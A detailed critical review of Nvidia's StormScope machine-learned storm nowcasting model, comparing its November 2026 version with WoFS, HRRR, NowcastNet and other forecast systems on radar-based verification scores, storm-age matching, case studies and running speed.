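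In December 2025, Vicens-Miquel and colleagues described a closer precedent in method, a diffusion model trained on radar-based rainfall alone and tested across the contiguous United States for a year. It takes the last three hourly rain totals and generates the change from the latest total to the next. At one hour it generally outperformed HRRR, but its skill fell quickly at two hours and further at three. The team attributed this to the model having no information about storms that had not yet formed. StormScope has satellite images and, in nearcasting, GFS data to fill that gap, and it kept its lead for longer. A second network by Vicens-Miquel's team corrects HRRR's forecasts and stayed ahead of HRRR for 12 hours, but it cannot replace HRRR because it needs those forecasts as input.

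Nvidia had earlier made a similar claim about StormCast, presenting it as the first AI model with improved skill at simulating extreme weather down to the kilometre scale, according to Axios' *New Nvidia model could bolster severe weather forecasts* (2024). StormCast's lead over HRRR depended on combining five runs, and Pathak, Cohen and colleagues described its single forecasts only as competitive. HRRRCast beat HRRR at 20 dBZ with as few as three ensemble members.

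StormCast is a particularly awkward precedent because it simulates storm dynamics more fully than StormScope does. Its storms have winds, updrafts and pools of cold air, whereas StormScope predicts only images. StormScope qualifies as "simulating storm dynamics" only if a realistic sequence of images is enough, and by that standard NowcastNet qualifies too.

StormScope appears to be the first model to beat HRRR for several hours across the contiguous United States with single, complete radar forecasts and without using a storm-scale numerical model. In January, the evidence for this covered only light rain and about the first three hours of the forecast.

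## The November 2026 version and its test against the Warn-on-Forecast System

The revised paper of 2 November 2026 describes a larger StormScope and compares it with WoFS, a more demanding benchmark than HRRR. Pathak and colleagues, now joined by researchers from NSSL, which develops WoFS, used 929 WoFS forecasts from March to August 2025. For storms of at least 40 dBZ, StormScope performed much better than WoFS over the first two hours. Its advantage then shrank, and for echoes of 55 dBZ or more, WoFS performed better at three hours.

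### What changed in the design

The November version forecasts in ten-minute steps, like the January version's nowcasting mode, so a three-hour forecast takes 18 steps. It uses no numerical model in training or when it runs, whereas the January version of StormScope needed a field from the global model GFS for forecasts beyond two hours.

| | January version, nowcasting | November version |
|---|---|---|
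| Grid | 6 km, 512 × 896 cells | 3 km, 1,024 × 1,792 cells |
| Radar forecast | Composite reflectivity | Composite and base reflectivity |
| Lightning | None | Input and forecast |
| Terrain height and radar coverage | None | Input |
| Experts per branch | Two | Three |
| Attention window | 31 × 31 patches, 744 km wide | 49 × 49 patches, 588 km wide |
| Longest lead time tested | 2 hours | 3 hours |

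A storm 10 km across now fills about nine cells instead of two or three. The finer grid has 114,688 patches, four times as many as before, and Pathak and colleagues widened the attention window from 31 to 49 patches a side. The window still covers a smaller area than it did before. Each block now computes about 275 million attention weights, ten times as many as before, whereas full attention would require about 13 billion.

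The lightning data come from the mapper on the GOES satellite. It registers an event each time a pixel lights up in a frame, so a single flash can produce many events. Pathak and colleagues count the events in each ten-minute period on a grid of 0.1°, about 11 km from north to south, and interpolate the counts to 3 km. A few violent storms produce most of the events, so the network receives log(1 + x) instead of the count x. Ten events become 2.4 and a thousand become 6.9, which keeps the largest storms from dominating the training.

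A satellite records the lightning, but only the radar branch uses that data. None of the satellite branch's 61 input channels carries it. Of those channels, 48 hold past satellite images, eight hold the noisy images the branch is cleaning up, and five hold latitude, longitude, terrain height and the sun's angle at two times. Forecasters in a region without radar could therefore still run the satellite branch by itself, but it would not forecast lightning.

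Base reflectivity indicates rain at the ground better than composite reflectivity does, because a strong composite echo may come from hail several kilometres up. The new map of radar coverage shows how near each cell is to a radar. Far from the nearest radar, the beam passes above shallow rain, so a weak echo there can mean something different from one close to the radar.

Each network has 261 million parameters. The whole system has three expert networks in each of two branches, for a total of about 1.6 billion parameters, but only one network runs at each step. In each branch, one expert removes noise at levels above 100, another between 100 and 3, and the third below 3. Given StormScope's spacing of noise levels, each expert handles about a third of the 100 steps. The high-noise expert made only five passes through the training data to limit overfitting, while the middle expert made ten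 and the low-noise expert made twenty.

The training years were the same as in January. Pathak and colleagues used 2024 data to choose between versions of the networks and kept 2025 data for the test.

Nvidia has apparently not published these networks. The paper announces no release, and the files Nvidia documented in spring 2026 have a different design. For the radar branch, Nvidia lists only 6 km variants that forecast composite reflectivity. The satellite branch does have a 3 km variant with ten-minute steps, but according to Nvidia's documentation it takes a single image, while the November version takes six. Nvidia released two more StormScope models in the summer, but the Meteosat model forecasts only satellite images, and the other estimates how much sunlight reaches the ground (Nvidia, *Earth-2 Checkpoints*, 2026). Users who download the documented Earth-2 Nowcasting files therefore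 get a model that Pathak and colleagues did not test against WoFS.

### How the comparison worked

NSSL had 951 WoFS forecasts available for the period. Pathak and colleagues excluded 22 with missing information or irregular time steps and used the other 929. The forecasts cover about 60 days on which forecasters expected severe weather, or roughly 15 forecasts a day. For each one, the team ran StormScope for the whole country from the same start time and kept only the area that WoFS covered. They scored both models every ten minutes for three hours against MRMS composite reflectivity. Each ensemble had 16 members, so the team left out two of the 18 WoFS members.

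To compute the CSI, Pathak and colleagues widened every forecast or observed event to a square of 11 by 11 cells, 33 km wide. If an observed storm fills one cell and the forecast puts it three cells (9 km) too far east, the two widened squares share eight columns, with three left over on each side. The CSI is then 8 / (8 + 3 + 3), or 0.57, whereas it would be zero without the widening.

Pathak and colleagues also corrected the WoFS forecasts, because the raw forecasts contain too many strong echoes and would have produced many false alarms. They used quantile mapping, which replaces each forecast value with the observed value that is equally rare. For example, if one cell in 200 reached 52 dBZ in WoFS forecasts but only 47 dBZ in MRMS, the method would lower 52 to 47. They calculated the correction separately for each lead time from 200 forecasts made in 2024, so it contains no information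 from the test year.

The correction changes the strength of the forecast storms but not their location. Pathak and colleagues point out that forecasters who know WoFS make a similar adjustment, either with a formula or from experience. Without the correction, much of StormScope's lead might have reflected a known fault of WoFS that its users can easily correct.

### The scores

The ensemble version of the FSS, called pFSS in the table, uses the same 33 km squares. WoFS scores include the correction.

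| Score | Model | 30 min | 60 min | 120 min | 180 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI, 40 dBZ | StormScope | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| | WoFS | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| pFSS, 40 dBZ | StormScope | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| | WoFS | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| CSI, 55 dBZ | StormScope | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| | WoFS | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| pFSS, 55 dBZ | StormScope | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
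| | WoFS | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

At 30 minutes and 40 dBZ, StormScope had a probability of detection (POD) of 0.75 and a success ratio (SR) of 0.75. For every 100 observed events, it had 75 hits and 25 misses. Three quarters of its forecast events were right, so it also had 25 false alarms. The CSI is

75 / (75 + 25 + 25) = 0.60.

WoFS had a probability of detection of 0.47 and a success ratio of 0.55. For every 100 observed events, that means 47 hits, 53 misses and about 38 false alarms, which gives a critical success index of 47/138, or 0.34.

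The headline gains of about 75 and 45 per cent are relative differences between such scores at 40 dBZ within the first two hours, and they vary with the score and the lead time. StormScope's CSI was 76 per cent higher than WoFS's at 30 minutes, 71 per cent higher at one hour, 46 per cent at two hours and 17 per cent at three. Its pFSS was 44 per cent higher at 30 minutes, 49 per cent at one hour, 26 per cent at two hours and 2 per cent at three.

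A forecast can show a large relative gain and still be only modestly accurate. At two hours, StormScope detected half of the 40 dBZ events, and 47 per cent of the events it forecast were false alarms, even though the scoring could give most of the credit to a storm forecast several kilometres out of place.

StormScope's CSI at 40 dBZ fell by more than half between 30 minutes and three hours, while WoFS's fell by a third. Most of the errors in WoFS were already present at 30 minutes, as expected if they came mainly from its starting state. StormScope starts from the observed echoes and loses this advantage as they decay. The January comparison with HRRR showed the same pattern, and the curves crossed after a little more than three hours. The November test stopped at three hours, so it does not show which model is better at 40 dBZ after that, although WoFS forecasts from each full hour extend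 to six.

### Why the lead reverses for the strongest storms

An echo of 55 dBZ usually indicates hail, so a 55 dBZ threshold picks out many of the storms that matter most for warnings. StormScope's CSI at this threshold was three times that of WoFS at 30 minutes. At two hours it was 0.07 against 0.06, a gap that could be mostly due to rounding, and at three hours WoFS was ahead on both scores. The POD, the SR and their ratio, the frequency bias, show how StormScope lost its lead. The frequency bias is below 1 when a model forecasts too few events.

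| Lead time | StormScope POD | StormScope SR | StormScope bias | WoFS POD | WoFS SR | WoFS bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 0.44 | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.8 |
| 60 min | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| 120 min | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| 180 min | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

StormScope forecast about as many of these events as occurred at 30 minutes, but fewer than half as many at two hours and under a third as many at three. Even if every event it forecast at three hours had been in the right place, its CSI could not have exceeded about 0.3. The few events it did forecast were right slightly more often than those WoFS forecast.

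StormScope's strong cores become rarer with each hour, which unpredictability alone would not explain. A generative model that has learned the right distribution should put strong cores in the wrong places at long lead times but still produce about as many as occur in reality. One plausible reason for the shortage is that small losses add up from step to step. If each of 18 steps lowered the peaks by 0.3 dB, a 60 dBZ core would fall below 55 dBZ.

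Quantile mapping, which Pathak and colleagues applied to WoFS, keeps the share of strong echoes close to the observed share at every lead time. They describe no such correction for StormScope, but it might help there too. The mapping could raise some of StormScope's weakened cores back above 55 dBZ, but it would also raise those in the wrong place, so the effect on the CSI is hard to predict.

### Whole storms and single forecasts

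As a check, Pathak and colleagues also counted storms instead of grid cells. They defined a storm as a connected area of at least 40 dBZ that covers more than 108 km² and reaches 45 dBZ somewhere. A forecast storm matched an observed one if their centres and edges were close enough. Two round storms of the minimum size could match with their centres nearly 40 km apart.

By the count of whole storms, StormScope had a CSI of 0.68 at 30 minutes, compared with 0.35 for WoFS. At two hours the scores were 0.33 and 0.26, and at three hours WoFS led by 0.24 to 0.22. The paper describes the result as matching the grid-cell comparison in size and in how it varies with lead time. The general decline does match, but in the last hour WoFS leads at 40 dBZ only when whole storms are counted.

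The team also gave each forecast a single score based on its total hits, misses and false alarms over all three hours. Both models had a valid score in 918 cases. StormScope scored higher in 863 of them (94 per cent), WoFS scored higher in 33, and the two tied in 22. This is strong evidence that a few unusual days did not produce the average result. StormScope may still have been worse for part of some forecasts in which it scored higher, because a large lead in the first hour can outweigh a deficit in the third.

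Pathak and colleagues calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average difference by repeatedly drawing random samples from the 929 forecasts. This method treats the forecasts as independent, but two that start half an hour apart cover mostly the same storms. If each day's forecasts counted as only one, the true intervals would be wider by a factor of √(929/60), or nearly four. The lead at one hour is too large for this to matter, but the small differences at three hours are less certain than the published intervals imply.

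### Reliability of the probabilities

StormScope's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies than those of WoFS during the first two hours, at both 40 and 55 dBZ. In the third hour, both ensembles had too little spread and were overconfident. The result is an improvement on StormScope's January ensemble, which was also overconfident, but the two tests are not directly comparable because they used different grids and days.

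Each probability in this test is the chance that a storm covers a randomly chosen cell in a 33 km square. Pathak and colleagues calculated the share of the square's cells above the threshold in each member, averaged it over the ensemble, and compared the result with the share that storms really covered. A value of 30 per cent can mean that all members have storms over 30 per cent of the square, or that 30 per cent of the members have storms over all of it. The diagrams do not test the chance that a storm occurs somewhere in the square, which can be much higher and is closer to what a warning forecaster needs.

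The diagrams also may not include the correction for strong echoes, because they are labeled "WoFS" without the "BC" that Pathak and colleagues use for corrected results. If they show the raw ensemble, some of its overconfidence comes from storms that are too strong rather than from members that are too similar.

### Extrapolation on the same cases

StormScope's lead over WoFS was largest at 30 minutes, when simply moving the radar echoes along works quite well. A model could therefore beat WoFS at that lead time without having learned anything about how storms develop. To rule this out, Pathak and colleagues ran three simpler methods on the same 929 cases. The first left the latest radar map unchanged, the second moved it along with the echoes' estimated motion, and the third was the 16-member pySTEPS ensemble. The team calculated these forecasts on an area extending about 290 km beyond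 the scored region on every side, so that storms could move in from outside.

StormScope scored higher than all three at every lead time and both thresholds. The simpler methods start with the same echoes, so its advantage does not come only from starting with the right ones. However, the advantage means little at three hours and 55 dBZ, where StormScope's CSI was 0.03 and its margin over extrapolation could be no larger.

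All the methods received radar maps ten minutes apart, although MRMS provides one every two minutes. This kept the inputs equal, but an operational extrapolation system could estimate motion more accurately from the more frequent maps, which would probably help it most in the first half hour.

### How the design affects the result

The CSI comparison disadvantages WoFS more than the pFSS comparison does, because it uses only the first member of each ensemble. Each WoFS member starts from a deliberately altered state, which no StormScope member does, and NSSL designed WoFS for forecasters to use the full ensemble. This may be one reason StormScope's gain at 30 minutes is 76 per cent in CSI but only 44 per cent in pFSS. The pFSS figure is the fairer summary of the two systems as forecasters would use them.

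Using MRMS as the reference also helps StormScope, which learned to produce MRMS maps. It learned both where storms go and what they look like after MRMS has merged data from overlapping radars. WoFS instead calculates an echo from its simulated rain and hail. The correction removes the average difference in strength but not differences in texture. Pathak and colleagues note that WoFS smooths fine structure and tends to merge neighbouring storms. After the widening to 33 km squares, a few large storms cover less of the map than many small ones with the same total area. That probably explains why the corrected WoFS still forecast only 75 to 85 per cent as many 40 dBZ events as occurred.

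Still, MRMS is a sensible reference, because forecasters use it to judge where storms are and WoFS takes most of its observations from MRMS. A test against hail reports or wind measurements would remove StormScope's advantage, but it would require a way to derive hail or wind from StormScope's images.

NSSL ran WoFS when and where forecasters expected severe storms, so the test contains few quiet days, little of the cool season and no regions far from the expected storms. This affects both models alike, and StormScope's lead on these days is real, but its scores would probably differ on ordinary days. Like the January test on heavy precipitation, this test can't show how often StormScope would predict a severe storm on a day without any.

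Matching the start times favours WoFS because it ignores how long each forecast takes to arrive. At 5:30 p.m., for example, the latest available WoFS forecast might be the one that started at 5:00, while StormScope has just produced one from the newest images. To predict the storms at 6:00, a forecaster would then choose between a one-hour WoFS forecast and a half-hour StormScope forecast. At 40 dBZ, their CSI values are 0.28 and 0.60, whereas a one-hour StormScope forecast scores 0.48. The same delay would also make WoFS overtake StormScope later.

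NSSL's involvement makes some other problems less likely, because its researchers know how WoFS should run and had no obvious reason to let it perform badly.

### A new satellite during the test

About four fifths of the test period, which ran from March to August, came after GOES-19 replaced GOES-16, the satellite whose images StormScope was trained on. According to NOAA's *GOES-19 Operational Declaration as GOES-East* (2025), the switch happened on 7 April 2025, and GOES-16 was to stop distributing data shortly afterwards. Pathak and colleagues mention only GOES-16 in their description of the data, but their forecasts after the switch almost certainly started from GOES-19 images.

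The January results had left open whether a change of satellite would seriously harm StormScope's forecasts. It cannot have done so, because StormScope beat WoFS over a period in which it mostly used a satellite it had not seen in training. The change may have harmed the forecasts slightly, but the paper gives no separate scores for the weeks before and after it. The lightning counts could be affected more than the images, because a slightly more sensitive mapper registers more events from the same flash.

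The sunlight model that Nvidia released in August supports this reading. It uses the same eight satellite channels, and Nvidia tested it on 2025 data that switched from GOES-16 to GOES-19 on 7 April. Compared with measurements at 14 ground stations, its average error was 50 watts per square metre, against 85 for HRRR's analysis. But that model only interprets the current image, while StormScope also has to produce 18 forecast steps.

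### Three tornado outbreaks

Pathak and colleagues illustrate the scores with storms that produced tornadoes. Neither model can represent tornadoes on a 3 km grid, so the comparison concerns the storms around them. In the main example, storms brought tornadoes and hail to eastern Nebraska and western Iowa on 17 April 2025, ten days after the change of satellite. The team judged that StormScope forecast the storms' track and strength more accurately than WoFS did.

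StormScope's advantage was less consistent in the other two cases than the paper's summary suggests. On 16 May, a tornado rated EF-3, the third-highest of six levels of damage, crossed the northern part of St. Louis. Pathak and colleagues found the StormScope and WoFS forecasts of its parent storm similar in quality. In the third case, a long-track EF-3 tornado in south-eastern Missouri on the night of 14 March, StormScope did better, although the storms it predicted began to lose their shape in the forecasts made 90 and 120 minutes ahead. The WoFS forecasts made that far ahead started before the storm had intensified and failed to keep it strong.

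WoFS was still useful that night. The University of Oklahoma's *Warn on Forecast System* (2025) reports that WoFS predicted a strong chance of a long-track tornado in Carter County, Missouri, apparently the same one. Forecasters in Paducah alerted emergency officials at 7:40 p.m., more than two hours before the tornado touched down there. The alert came close to the start of the earlier of the two WoFS runs in which Pathak and colleagues found the echo too weak. Each WoFS member also simulates the wind and rotation inside the storm, which StormScope does not forecast, so forecasters using WoFS can look at more than the echo.

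## Storms that form after the forecast starts, and the comparison with NowcastNet

StormScope's scores against WoFS combine storms that existed at the start of the forecast with storms that formed later. At short lead times most storms already existed, so a model could score well just by moving them correctly. Pathak and colleagues therefore scored new storms separately to test whether StormScope can predict those too. They also compared it with NowcastNet, a machine-learned model that forecasts rain from radar alone.

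### Matching forecast storms with real ones

The scoring program defines a storm as a connected area with reflectivity of at least 40 dBZ that covers more than 108 km² (at least 13 grid cells) and reaches 45 dBZ somewhere. Grid cells that touch only at a corner count as connected. The whole-storm comparison with WoFS uses the same definition.

The program then compares each forecast storm with each observed storm at the same moment. If d_c is the distance between their centres and d_b the gap between their edges, both in kilometres, the pair scores

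T = ½ · [(40 − d_c)/40 + (40 − d_b)/40],

where either fraction counts as zero if the distance is more than 40 km. A pair can match if T is above 0.2, and each storm can have only one partner. When several candidates compete, the program prefers a partner of similar size. Size plays no part in deciding whether two storms are close enough, however, so a small forecast storm can match a very large real one.

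The program finds a storm's age by tracking it from map to map. If a storm overlaps one on the previous map by even a single cell, its age continues from that storm's; otherwise, its age is zero. For storms that form after the forecast starts, the forecast and observed ages must also agree to within 10 minutes.

Suppose a forecast starts at 5:00 and a real storm first meets the conditions at 5:30. The table compares two possible forecasts of this storm, both checked at 6:00.

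| | Real storm | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appears | 5:30 | 5:40 | 5:50 |
| Age at 6:00 | 30 min | 20 min | 10 min |
| Distance between centres | – | 20 km | 20 km |
| Gap between edges | – | 8 km | 8 km |
| T | – | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Result | – | Hit | Miss and false alarm |

Both forecasts are close enough in space, since T = ½ · (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.65, but forecast B fails because its storm is 20 minutes late. That storm will also count as an error on every later map, however well placed it is, because the two storms age at the same rate.

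Storms that already existed at 5:00 only have to match in space, because the forecast has no record of when they formed. For these storms, the only metric Pathak and colleagues report by age is the probability of detection (POD).

### WoFS and the age of storms

The idea of scoring WoFS by storm age came from NSSL. Guerra, Skinner and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of NSSL Warn-On-Forecast System Accuracy by Storm Age*, tracked storms through 1,416 WoFS forecasts from 2017 to 2021. In one example, a 45-minute forecast for western Oklahoma on 2 May 2018, WoFS matched three storms, missed one and produced two false alarms, so the POD was 3/4. They could not sort false alarms by age, because a false alarm has no matching real storm whose age they could use. The November paper avoids this problem for new storms by using the age of the forecast storm.

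Guerra and colleagues found that WoFS detected 70 to 90 per cent of storms that were at least an hour old when the forecast started, but only about 30 per cent of storms that formed two to three hours into the forecast. WoFS takes in new observations every 15 minutes, so an hour-old storm has been through about four rounds of correction when the forecast starts, while a storm that forms later has been through none. StormScope doesn't need these corrections because its input includes every echo on the latest radar map at full strength.

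These detection rates are hard to reconcile with WoFS's Critical Success Index (CSI) in the November test, which was only 0.35 at 30 minutes for whole storms of all ages. Even if WoFS had detected just 60 of every 100 storms, a CSI of 0.35 would imply 71 false alarms per 100 storms. The two studies covered different years and used slightly different thresholds and minimum sizes, but these differences don't obviously explain so large a gap. An unusually poor WoFS result would make StormScope look better by comparison.

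### Results for new storms

StormScope did better than WoFS on storms that reached 45 dBZ within 20 minutes of the start, but its performance declined for storms that formed later. Plain extrapolation cannot turn a 35 dBZ echo into a 45 dBZ one, so StormScope does more than move existing echoes. The pySTEPS ensemble in the November test could strengthen echoes with random noise, but its settings allowed new rain only near existing rain.

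Most of these early storms must already have been growing when the forecast started, though. A cloud takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to reach its full height, and its echo then has to spread over 13 cells before the program counts it. A storm that qualifies at 5:20 had usually begun to grow by 5:00, and many such storms probably had a weak echo on the last observed radar map. The result is good evidence that StormScope can predict that young storms will strengthen, but weak evidence that it can predict storms that haven't started to grow.

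The timing rule is also easier to meet for early storms. StormScope's first map is for 5:10, so it can show a storm that forms at 5:20 at most 10 minutes too early, but it can show one that forms at 7:00 nearly two hours too early. Part of the decline may therefore come from the rule rather than the model. Another part may come from StormScope's gradual loss of strong echoes, since a new storm that peaks at 44 dBZ does not count.

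A flaw in the tracking may cause some old storms to be counted as new. A storm that barely exceeds the minimum size is about 12 km across. At 90 km an hour, it moves 15 km between two maps 10 minutes apart, so it no longer overlaps its earlier position and the program treats it as new. A model that merely moved this storm along could then be credited with predicting a new one. Guerra and colleagues used maps five minutes apart, on which the same storm would still overlap its earlier position. The problem affects only small, fast storms and applies to WoFS as well, but the test includes days with tornado outbreaks, when storms often move fast.

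Scoring extrapolation on new storms in the same way would be a direct check. The paper's comparison with extrapolation uses grid-cell scores, which do not separate new storms from old ones.

### What the satellite images may contribute

If the top of a growing cloud rises at 5 metres per second, it climbs 3 km in the 10 minutes between two satellite images. The air gets about 6 or 7 °C colder with each kilometre, so the cloud top cools by roughly 20 °C. This cooling shows clearly in the 10.35 µm infrared channel, often before radar detects any rain. StormScope receives an hour of such images.

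Forecasters used this signal long before deep learning. *Physically Explainable Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Using GOES-16 Satellite Observations* (2023) cites a 2006 method that predicted new storms by tracking growing cumulus clouds in daytime GOES images.

The signal is not always available. A young cloud 5 km across spans only about two cells of the 3 km grid, and the icy top of an older storm can hide it completely. Until a cloud forms, the images contain little information about the low-level moisture and wind that will produce it. Most of the clouds that will become storms two hours later do not yet exist when the forecast starts, which would explain why StormScope's performance declines so soon.

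How much the satellite images contribute to StormScope's success with new storms is unknown. They fill 48 of the 75 input channels in its radar branch, but the paper includes no test without them. The usual test is an ablation, in which developers remove an input, retrain the network and measure how much worse it performs. The success could come from the satellite images, from weak echoes on the radar maps, or from what the network has learned about terrain and time of day.

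Other teams have run such tests. *Thunderstorm nowcasting with deep learning* (2022) trained a model on different combinations of five data sources. Radar was the most useful source for predicting hail and heavy rain. Satellite images were less useful but could still perform well, especially together with lightning data. The paper's first author, Jussi Leinonen, is also an author of the StormScope paper. *MAG-Net* (2026) combined radar and satellite data and included a matched evaluation of what the satellite data adds.

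Leinonen's result makes it plausible that satellite images help StormScope, but that result is an average over all situations. Where radar already shows a strong echo, a satellite image adds little. Satellite images should help most with new storms, so an ablation of StormScope would have to report results for those storms separately.

### Comparing rain rates with reflectivity

NowcastNet forecasts rain in millimetres an hour and StormScope forecasts reflectivity in dBZ, so a threshold such as 40 dBZ cannot apply to both. Converting one into the other would not solve this, because the usual formulas disagree in heavy rain, by about 15 mm an hour at 50 dBZ.

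Pathak and colleagues set the thresholds by percentile instead. From 200 storm cases in 2024, they collected all cells with at least 20 dBZ in the radar maps and all cells with at least 0.5 mm an hour in the MRMS rain estimates, then calculated the percentiles of each set. If the 90th percentile were 42 dBZ for radar and 14 mm an hour for rain, for example, a StormScope event would be a cell of at least 42 dBZ and a NowcastNet event a cell of at least 14 mm an hour, which is the top tenth of each set.

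The cut-off for a "rainy" cell affects the result. If there are 10,000 rainy cells, the top tenth contains 1,000. If a lower cut-off adds 5,000 cells of drizzle, the top tenth grows to 1,500, and weaker rain counts as an event. Pathak and colleagues tried 64 pairs of cut-offs and looked for those at which the two kinds of map agreed best on the amount of rain and the number and position of storms. They acknowledge that the choice remains partly arbitrary. The maps agreed best on the number of cells and storms at about 0.1 mm an hour, but the team chose 0.5, which was still within the range they considered acceptable and closer to the usual definition of light rain.

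The method still compares each model with its own reference map. Hail produces a very strong echo without a matching amount of rain, so the top 0.1 per cent of cells may be in different places on the two maps. If one kind of map is smoother, its events are also easier to predict. Pathak and colleagues warn that such mismatches can look like differences in skill, so a small gap between the two models is weak evidence that one is better.

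### The scores against NowcastNet

For moderate and heavy rain, NowcastNet had a slightly higher CSI than StormScope at all lead times. For the most extreme rain, above the 99.9th percentile, StormScope had the higher CSI for the first 100 minutes. It also did better on every probabilistic score.

A map the size of a WoFS domain has 90,000 cells, each 3 km wide. If a fifth of them are rainy, only about 18 cells, or 160 km², lie above the 99.9th percentile. These cells matter a great deal for flash floods and hail, but there are so few that a score at this threshold depends heavily on the exact position of a few storm cores.

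StormScope's slightly lower CSI and its better probabilities may both come from sampling outcomes in proportion to their likelihood. Suppose a storm has a 60 per cent chance of hitting one town and a 40 per cent chance of hitting another. A model that always picks the likelier town is right 60 per cent of the time. A model that samples picks the first town in 60 per cent of its forecasts and the second in 40 per cent, so a single forecast is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time.

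| Model | Single forecast correct | CSI | Ensemble's chance for the likelier town | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the likelier town | 60% | 0.43 | 100% | 60% |
| Draws samples | 52% | 0.35 | 60% | 60% |

The first model scores better when forecasts are judged one at a time, although its ensemble is badly overconfident. NowcastNet seems to behave more like this first model. Pathak and colleagues found NowcastNet's ensembles "dramatically overconfident" at every threshold and lead time, meaning their members are too similar. NowcastNet's design makes this likely, because a network without random inputs predicts the large-scale motion and growth of the rain, and the random part mainly adds detail.

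NowcastNet is therefore at least as good as StormScope at forecasting moderate and heavy rain if the user will look at only one map, but StormScope is clearly better at estimating the chance of a dangerous storm.

NowcastNet looks much worse in the paper's case studies than in its CSI scores. For the supercell that produced the St. Louis tornado on 16 May 2025, the NowcastNet forecast made 110 minutes ahead put the storm roughly 100 km too far west, an error of about 55 km an hour in the storm's motion. Pathak and colleagues also describe NowcastNet's rain as noisy and often without coherent storm structure, and conclude that StormScope is consistently more accurate in such cases. But NowcastNet could not have matched StormScope's average CSI if it regularly misplaced storms by 100 km, so the case studies don't represent its usual performance.

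### Rivals that StormScope has not met

NowcastNet dates from 2023, and newer models have overtaken it. One comes from the Tsinghua University group that developed NowcastNet. In *NowcastDiT*, published in September 2026, Xu, Guo and colleagues use a diffusion transformer, the same general type of network as StormScope, and test it on MRMS rain rates over the United States.

| Model | Mean CSI | CSI, 16 mm/h | CSI, 32 mm/h |
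|---|---|---|---|
| NowcastNet | 0.224 | 0.115 | 0.073 |
| Plain diffusion transformer | 0.234 | 0.102 | 0.061 |
| NowcastDiT | 0.270 | 0.137 | 0.096 |

The plain diffusion transformer beat NowcastNet on average but not in heavy rain. NowcastDiT improved on that transformer in two ways. It starts from noise that is similar from one forecast map to the next, which makes the rain move more smoothly, and it has a second stage of training. In that stage, the network generates several forecasts for each case, a program scores them, and training steers the network towards the better ones. The score includes the CSI, so NowcastDiT has an advantage on this measure over models that weren't trained for it.

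NowcastDiT's CSI at 32 mm an hour was 31 per cent higher than NowcastNet's. StormScope's CSI in heavy rain was slightly lower than NowcastNet's, so NowcastDiT might well beat StormScope too, but the two tests used different cases and scoring methods, and only a direct comparison could confirm this. NowcastDiT's table has no score for the quality of its probabilities, which is where StormScope is strongest. Training that rewards a high CSI could even make those probabilities worse, because it favours the most likely outcome over samples that reflect how likely each outcome is.

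Among the models that imitate numerical forecasts, WoFSCast is the most obvious one missing from the comparisons scored against radar. Pathak and colleagues compared StormScope with it only through forecasters' ratings. According to NSSL, WoFSCast received accuracy ratings similar to those of WoFS in testbed trials in 2025. If it also scores like WoFS against radar, StormScope would probably beat it over the first two hours. But WoFSCast has changed since those trials. The programme for NOAA's August workshop (2026) lists a talk on new developments in the model and its performance in the 2026 spring trial.

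No published test compares StormScope with HRRRCast or with Google's models either. Google's Global MetNet would be a particularly useful comparison, because it predicts probabilities directly and, like StormScope's satellite branch, works where there is no radar. Google's newer global model, WeatherNext 3, takes in live images from geostationary satellites and starts a new forecast every hour. Google reports that it cuts errors in rain probabilities by up to half compared with numerical models. Its grid spacing of about 10 km is too coarse for single storm cores but fine enough for a comparison over larger neighbourhoods. The published tests also leave out RRFS, a numerical model that entered service the day after the revised paper appeared.

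As of early December 2026, no group outside the StormScope team appears to have published its own scores for the model. *Seeing Inside the Storm* (2026) compared a new model with 11 others, including NowcastNet and DGMR, on severe storms in the United States, and *FreCast* (2026) used six others for comparison, including NowcastNet, but neither paper tested StormScope. Erickson, McGovern and Hill (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms*, mention StormScope but wrongly describe it as an imitation of a numerical model. They compared their own network, which forecasts tornadic storms up to 30 minutes ahead, with HRRR rather than StormScope.

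Two other reports from 2026 are not independent tests of StormScope. OpenSnow's *StormNet ranks first outperforming Google and other models in NOAA severe weather* announces that the company's storm model came first in NOAA's spring trial, but that ranking covered forecasts three to seven days ahead. Nvidia, which developed StormScope, reports that a hail model based on it at Colorado State University gives skilful forecasts two to three hours ahead, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for earlier methods. The hail model is a regional version trained on other data.

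StormScope is harder to include in a comparison than most other models. The usual tests give each model a short series of radar images of a small area, such as the 128 by 128 point images that FreCast used. StormScope's radar branch also needs satellite images, and its networks have learned fixed positions on a map of the whole country. Other groups could still test the published 6 km files on full national maps, but not the November version, which Nvidia has apparently not released.

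## How fast it runs compared with conventional methods

A two-hour forecast that takes half an hour to produce is useful for only an hour and a half. The November version of StormScope takes about five and a half minutes to forecast two hours for the whole country on two graphics processors. This is faster than WoFS and much faster than HRRR, but slow for a machine-learned model. The published time appears to be for a single forecast, and a full ensemble would need either many more processors or more than an hour.

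### Nvidia's speed claims

Nvidia announced that Earth-2 Nowcasting makes its predictions "in just minutes" but gave speedup factors only for two other models. Nvidia said CorrDiff, which adds detail to coarse forecasts, is up to 500 times as fast as traditional methods, and FourCastNet3, a global forecast model, is up to 60 times as fast as competing methods. According to heise online's *Nvidia releases three open-source AI models for weather forecasting*, the 500-fold figure is relative to systems that run on conventional processors.

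Nvidia measures CorrDiff's running time for a whole country in seconds on a graphics processor. But CorrDiff only refines a forecast that another model has already computed, so its speed is a poor guide to StormScope's.

In the announcement, Amir Givati, director of the Israel Meteorological Service, also reported that "Earth-2 models" cut computing time by 90 per cent compared with a conventional model at 2.5 km resolution. That makes them ten times as fast, far less than 500 times. His service was running CorrDiff at that point and only planned to use Earth-2 Nowcasting.

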